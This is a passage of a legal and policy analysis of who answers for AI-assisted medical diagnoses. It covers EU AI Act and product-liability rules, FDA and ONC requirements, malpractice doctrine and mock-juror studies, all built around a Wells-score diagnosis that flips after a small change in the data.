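Most duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, so a calculator that only adds up Wells points is probably not covered. Diagnostic software trained on patient data fits the definition and can be high-risk as a medical device. The Act also lists tools for the triage of emergency patients as high-risk. A general chatbot may not be classed as high-risk even if a doctor uses it for diagnosis, because classification depends largely on the supplier's intended use.

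The table lists the four articles most relevant here. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system professionally, such as a hospital.

| Article | Main requirement | Does it reach one revised pulse? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | The system must be able to record events automatically | Possibly, but it does not list patients' values among the events |
| 14, human oversight | The design must let the person overseeing the system interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance and override it | It covers the decision about one patient, but requires no record of the reason |
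| 26, deployers' duties | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, ensure that input data under its control are relevant, and keep logs under its control for at least six months | It covers input data in general, but requires no explanation of a revision |
| 86, explanation | A person whom certain decisions seriously affect can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | It covers an individual decision, but not for every medical tool |

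Article 12 lets manufacturers decide much of what their systems log. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring its operation. A manufacturer could argue that a corrected pulse is relevant to all three, or that a summary of errors is enough. Article 12 sets minimum log contents, including some input data, only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces.

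Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation for most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage. A patient could therefore ask a hospital what part a triage tool played in a decision that seriously affected them. The right does not apply if a tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Hospitals do not yet have to comply with Articles 12, 14 and 26, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review notes that medical devices are in the later group.

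The rules themselves may also change before then. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, some requirements for AI in regulated products may be limited where product law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. This power covers Articles 12 and 14 but not Articles 26 and 86, so the manufacturer's logging duties are less settled than the hospital's duty to keep any logs it controls.

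### The FDA's test of independent review

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. One condition, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the manufacturer must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations for a decision about an individual patient. Software that does not meet this condition is not banned, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

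According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant patient information and identify what is known and unknown, according to The National Law Review. This is easy for a Wells calculator but much harder for a neural network, because a list of inputs does not show why a four-beat-a-minute change in heart rate changed the result.

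The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible, The National Law Review reports. A tool for patients with sudden breathlessness is therefore more likely to count as a device than one for a routine clinic.

The test applies to the product in general, not to its use with one patient. Software can pass it without storing either result, and whether or not this doctor reviewed the basis for the new label after changing the pulse. A display designed for independent review could still help when the label changes. If it showed that the heart-rate item had gone from 1.5 points to none and that every other item was unchanged, the doctor would see the cause at once.

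### American certification of health records

ONC's certification rules affect more hospitals and physicians than just those that buy AI products. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of American hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system in 2024. The rules cover decision support as well as the audit log, and ONC has just cut back the decision-support requirements.

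The older text, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), separates evidence-based tools from predictive ones. For evidence-based tools, the software must let users give feedback and let selected staff export it. The export must include at least the tool's intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. For predictive tools, the software had to give selected users access to a description of the model, including its intended use, training data, validation and known risks. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

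ONC's HTI-5 final rule, published in October 2026 and effective 28 December 2026, removes the requirements for these descriptions and for risk management. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the feedback requirement for evidence-based tools and the privacy and security criteria, which include the audit log, remain in force. ONC made the change partly because developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the descriptions. According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that the burden of vetting AI would shift to them.

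The objection has some force when a diagnosis flips. Few doctors would read about a model's training data during an ordinary shift, but someone investigating why a small revision changed a diagnosis might need that information. Hospitals that want it will increasingly have to ask for it in their contracts with suppliers. The same contracts could require tools to store superseded inputs and results.

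The surviving feedback requirement comes closer to recording a single decision than the descriptions did, but the minimum feedback it requires does not include the pulse or any other input. The requirement may not cover the Wells score used in the running case, because the score could count as a predictive tool. ONC's *Decision support* defines a predictive tool as one whose model derives relationships from training data, and Wells and colleagues used logistic regression to derive the score's points from patient data. Yet many people would call the score an evidence-based rule, and ONC leaves the classification to the developer.

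If the developer treats the score as evidence-based and the record software runs it, a reviewer could match the feedback data to the audit log by time. The feedback might show that the doctor ordered a D-dimer test at 14.20, and the log might show that somebody had changed the pulse five minutes earlier. Neither has to include the doctor's reason, so the reviewer would still have to look for it in the notes.

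## Who answers for a diagnosis that was kept or changed

A patient who sues over harm from a wrong diagnosis normally has to prove negligence, because the error alone does not make anyone legally responsible. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, say the patient must show three things: the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, and this failure caused the injury.

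The standard of care for doctors has traditionally been what other doctors normally do, which expert witnesses explain to the court. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that courts in some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. A careful doctor can be wrong without being negligent under either standard.

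### Four ways the decision can turn out

The doctor who has seen both Wells labels can keep the diagnosis of embolism and go ahead with the scan, or change it to another, such as pneumonia, and either choice may be wrong.

| The doctor's choice | What the patient had | What a claim could be about |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps embolism and scans | Embolism | Probably nothing |
| Keeps embolism and scans | Pneumonia | A needless scan, bleeding from an anti-clotting drug, or late antibiotics |
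| Changes to pneumonia | Pneumonia | Probably nothing |
| Changes to pneumonia | Embolism | A missed or late diagnosis |

When a doctor's decision to keep or change a diagnosis turns out right, nobody is likely to ask how the doctor made it. The doctor may not have noticed that the tool's diagnosis changed. A hospital that reviews only the cases that ended badly will therefore miss doctors who handled such a change poorly but were lucky.

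Whether a missed embolism was negligent can depend on whether the doctor ordered the D-dimer test that a total of 3 points calls for. If the doctor ordered it and the result was negative, the remaining risk was only about 0.8%, and most doctors would have done the same. If the doctor took "unlikely" as a reason to skip the test, the patient went home with a risk of about 17%, and few expert witnesses would defend that decision.

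Claims over a needless scan are harder to win, because the patient also has to prove causation. Suppose the doctor skipped the D-dimer test and sent the patient straight to CT, where the dye caused a severe allergic reaction. The patient would usually have to show that following the pathway would more likely than not have avoided the scan. In people without an embolism, the D-dimer test is negative only about 57% of the time, so the patient would barely meet that standard.

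Seeing the label change can help or hurt the doctor's defence. Mello and Guha point out that patients struggle to prove that a doctor should have known a tool's output was unreliable, partly because models work better for some groups of patients than others. A doctor who saw the label change after a four-beat difference has less of an excuse, because the change was a warning that the patient was close to the cut-off. But it also gives the doctor a sound reason to set the label aside and rely on the examination and a further test.

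If a language model changes its diagnosis when the same case is reworded, a clinician would find it harder to defend acting on the second answer without checking further than acting on a single answer that gave no sign of trouble.

The people who judge the case later will also know how it ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, it is difficult to convince jurors that a radiologist should be excused for missing it. Hindsight could distort how people judge a flip in the same way. If the patient had an embolism, 102 will look like the true reading and 98 like the mistake, and the reverse if the patient had pneumonia.

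### Hospitals and developers in American courts

A hospital may have to pay for the negligence of the doctors it employs, and it can also be negligent itself. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the hospital allegedly harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

In the running case, the hospital could reasonably have known which version of the Wells score its software runs, whether the screen shows the total beside the label, and whether its staff had learned what to do near the cut-off. It could not have known that a monitor would show 102 for this patient. If its logs show dozens of diagnoses that changed after tiny revisions to the data, the hospital also has evidence of a general problem that no single doctor could see.

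Whoever sets a cut-off makes a decision about future patients. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* presents a teaching case in which a hospital's sepsis tool alerts a nurse when the predicted risk is 25% or higher. If a corrected temperature lowered a patient's risk from 26% to 24%, the alert would disappear. The nurse might then do less for the patient because of a cut-off that someone else chose.

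The developer is usually in the best position to know how sensitive a tool is to small changes in patient data. It can run perturbation tests before selling the product and design a display that shows how close a patient is to the cut-off. Yet American patients have found it hard to sue developers. According to Mello and Guha, courts have been reluctant to apply product liability, the law on defective goods, to software because it is not tangible. Federal law also blocks some claims in state courts over devices that the FDA has cleared. Most states require the patient to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed.

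A flipped diagnosis could make a safer design easier to identify. For a Wells calculator, a patient could propose a display that warns when normal measurement error could reverse the label. For a neural network, the patient must show how and why the software made an error, not only that it made one. Such patients normally lack evidence like two results from data that differ in only one input. These results show which input changed the answer, but not why the model gave it so much weight.

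Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's confusing interface had led physicians to believe wrongly that they had scheduled medication. This suggests that a developer can be liable for a misleading display even if the software's calculation is correct.

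*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is closer to the doctor's position. Physicians followed a heart-screening program that had wrongly classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against the physicians to go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the program's output or reached the right decision on their own. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law and its licence left the final decision to the physicians.

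None of the court decisions that Mello and Guha describe involves a diagnosis that changed after a small change in patient data. *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic* did involve a changed setting, when a human error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a lethal dose of morphine. But the pump worked as programmed, and nobody had to choose between two conflicting recommendations.

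Hospitals and developers can divide some of the responsibility in advance by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor deployment. A diagnosis that changes because of a small change in the data may not fall clearly into either category. For example, hospital staff might miscount a pulse and move a patient across the cut-off, but the developer chose a design in which one missed beat could change the diagnosis.

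### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product, which ends the argument over whether software is one. A tool can count even if it is free to use, as long as someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

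The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive covered products from before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixes this by changing the wording to "after 8 December". A tool that a hospital installed earlier stays under the old directive, but courts may have to decide whether a retrained model released later is a new product.

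Under the directive, a patient must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning.

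A Wells calculator that changes its label when the heart rate goes from 98 to 102 beats a minute is working as designed, so that change alone is unlikely to make it defective. A calculator that applied the wrong cut-off would be much more likely to count as defective. Diagnostic software that gave a different answer after a rewording that didn't change the meaning falls somewhere between the two. Rewording is certainly a foreseeable use, but a manufacturer could reply that its instructions told doctors to expect some variation and to check the answer.

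Patients should also find it easier to get evidence. Once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a developer that never stored the superseded result may have nothing to hand over.

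The directive leaves the doctor's liability to national law, but it stops a manufacturer from paying the patient less because a doctor also made a mistake. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. The manufacturer also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a licence like the one in the *Sampson* case would not protect it from a claim under the directive. Compensation can be lower if the patient was partly at fault. A manufacturer might argue this if a patient knowingly denied a recent operation and so lost the 1.5 points that would have made the label "likely".

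A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has ruled out this defence. The defence would be hard to use for an unstable diagnosis, because rerunning a model on a reworded case takes little effort and researchers have published the method.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with a tool

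Tobia and colleagues tested how much a tool's advice affects blame. In March 2020, they gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the physician's decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

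| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Agreement with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the physician gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants therefore gave almost twice as much weight to agreement with the AI as to standard care, even though the AI's advice was wrong in both versions where the physician followed it.

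The averages come from 1,356 people, after Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story. Excluding that many people can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, but the results held when the researchers included everyone.

*AI and Increased Medical Liability?* (Tacconelli, 2023) reports the same pattern in new samples of 1,188 American laypeople, 1,367 German laypeople and 198 physicians. The physicians were much more lenient overall, which matters in Germany, where judges rely on medical experts instead of a jury. Two of the three original researchers are also listed as authors of the replication by Tacconelli, Stremitzer and colleagues, so it is not fully independent.

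Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses, which are closer to the running case. They asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
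|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed but the radiologist did not | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but how much participants blamed the radiologist depended on the AI's answer. Participants who were told the AI's error rate were more lenient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that knowing the error rate also made participants more lenient when the AI disagreed with the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right until told otherwise.

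People's judgments of the radiologist also depended on how the radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 participants, in which the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag.

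This gives doctors a legal reason, as well as clinical ones, to record their own estimate before using a tool. But the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's flag also read it twice, so participants may have rewarded the extra effort rather than the independent first opinion. A version of the study in which both readings came after the flag would separate the two explanations. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

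In an older, more realistic experiment, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*) sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to 1,000 American adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The case concerned possible appendicitis. In some versions the physician used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results much as the Wells score does. The patient scored either 4, which pointed away from appendicitis, or 7, which made it probable. The physician either followed the score or went against it, and the outcome was equally bad in every version.

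The two published accounts of this experiment disagree on whether using the score affected the verdict. The 2006 conference summary reports that jurors were more likely to find against a physician who used the score, saw a high total and ignored it. The later journal abstract, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), reports that using the score had no influence on the verdict, and that jurors cared more about whether the decision to operate suited the patient's symptoms. The journal version probably deserves more weight because it is the later analysis. Both accounts agree that jurors who found a physician liable wanted a harsher punishment if the physician had defied the score.

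Physicians might therefore face less risk in a full trial than the short written stories suggest. Jurors in the filmed trial had symptoms to consider as well as the tool's output, whereas the AI's answer may be one of the few facts that stand out in a short story. AI was also much less familiar in 2006, so jurors today may expect more of a tool.

No participant in these experiments saw a tool give two answers about the same patient. After a flip, either diagnosis the doctor chooses agrees with one of the tool's answers and contradicts the other. If the answer the doctor rejected was correct, the patient's lawyer could cite it, as when the doctor kept embolism and the patient had pneumonia. The doctor's lawyer could reply that a tool whose answer depends on a difference of four heartbeats deserves little deference, and the results on error rates suggest that jurors might accept this argument.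 Researchers could test this easily by adding a flip to the brain-bleed story.

Studies of mock jurors cannot show how often doctors lose real cases. As Tobia and colleagues note, most malpractice claims end in a settlement, and real jurors would hear expert witnesses from both sides. Survey participants usually answer alone, whereas a jury deliberates. Participants also judge cases in which harm has already occurred, so the results don't account for how likely each decision was to cause it. A doctor who rejects a tool's advice, sure that it is wrong, might face harsher jurors but is also less likely to injure the patient and end up in court.

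### The dispute over who should take the blame

In a survey by Khullar and colleagues, 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians thought physicians should be responsible for an error in care that involved AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to say the vendor (43.8% against 32.9%) or the healthcare organisation (29.2% against 22.6%) should be responsible. Some people must have chosen more than one party, since each group's figures add up to more than 100%.

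The case for holding clinicians responsible is that they make the final decision and have information the tool lacks. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* gives the example of an emergency patient with early sepsis and borderline vital signs. A tool might rate the patient fit to go home, while an experienced doctor senses that something is wrong. If the law excused doctors who followed the tool, they would have less reason to act on that suspicion. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who must be able to explain the decision.

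Critics object that this makes clinicians take the blame for systems they did not choose and cannot inspect. A brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, reported by Healthcare in Europe, argues that organisations increasingly expect physicians to use AI to avoid errors, although laws to support physicians are not yet in place. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* advises that developers may face less litigation risk if their marketing and training materials make clear that a tool does not replace independent medical judgment. Such a statement takes the developer almost no effort, but it does not give an emergency doctor more time to exercise that judgment.

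*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that doctors may be negligent if they rely on a flawed recommendation, but that as accurate tools become part of the standard of care, doctors may also be negligent if they ignore the tools' recommendations. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, the profession in Europe has not yet developed a standard for using AI that doctors could check their decisions against.

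Defenders of clinician responsibility can answer that doctors have always relied on equipment few of them could explain, such as laboratory analysers, and are responsible for how they use the results. But laboratories measure their own error, so a doctor can judge whether two results really differ. Most diagnostic tools come with no equivalent figure for how much their output varies after a trivial change in the patient data.

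The objection is therefore strong for some tools and weak for others. With the Wells score, the doctor can see every item and both cut-offs, so it seems fair to expect a sensible response when the label changes. With a neural network that shows only a coloured warning, the doctor can check the pulse and order another test but can't tell why the warning disappeared. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could control: the clinician for the accuracy of the reading and the next step in care, the hospital for the choice of tool and the training, and the developer for how the output behaves and what the screen shows.

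When responsibility is divided, patients may have to pursue three defendants who each blame the others. The EU directive deals with part of this problem by letting the patient recover the full amount from any one of several liable companies, which then settle the shares among themselves. This rule doesn't cover hospitals and doctors who are liable only for negligence, unless national law provides something similar.

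### Whether fear of liability changes care

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians who discussed psychiatric care worried about the legal risk when their own assessment differed from an AI recommendation. One expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would be at fault if the patient died. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, though not specifically in connection with AI.

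It is much less certain whether the worry makes them follow a tool. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. That is a reasonable inference from how mock jurors behave, but the experiments did not observe radiologists at work. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Fear of blame could have contributed to the increase, but so could trust in the AI.

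Experience with a tool may reduce the fear. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* followed the introduction of a program that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Beforehand, one radiologist said that liability was "making a few people feel slightly vulnerable". After it was introduced, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the program but soon became comfortable overriding it, noting that they could see the patient's history and earlier images and it could not. These findings may not apply to an emergency doctor with two conflicting labels. They come from interviews with a small number of people about a program that sorts X-rays, and British doctors do not face American juries.

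A doctor who fears blame may order every available test instead of following the new label. Baird warns that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up, and everyone shares the expense. On the Dutch figures, a doctor who sent 1,000 patients with 3 points straight to CT would order about 477 scans that a negative D-dimer would have avoided. Those scans would find about four more embolisms, or about one for every 120 scans.
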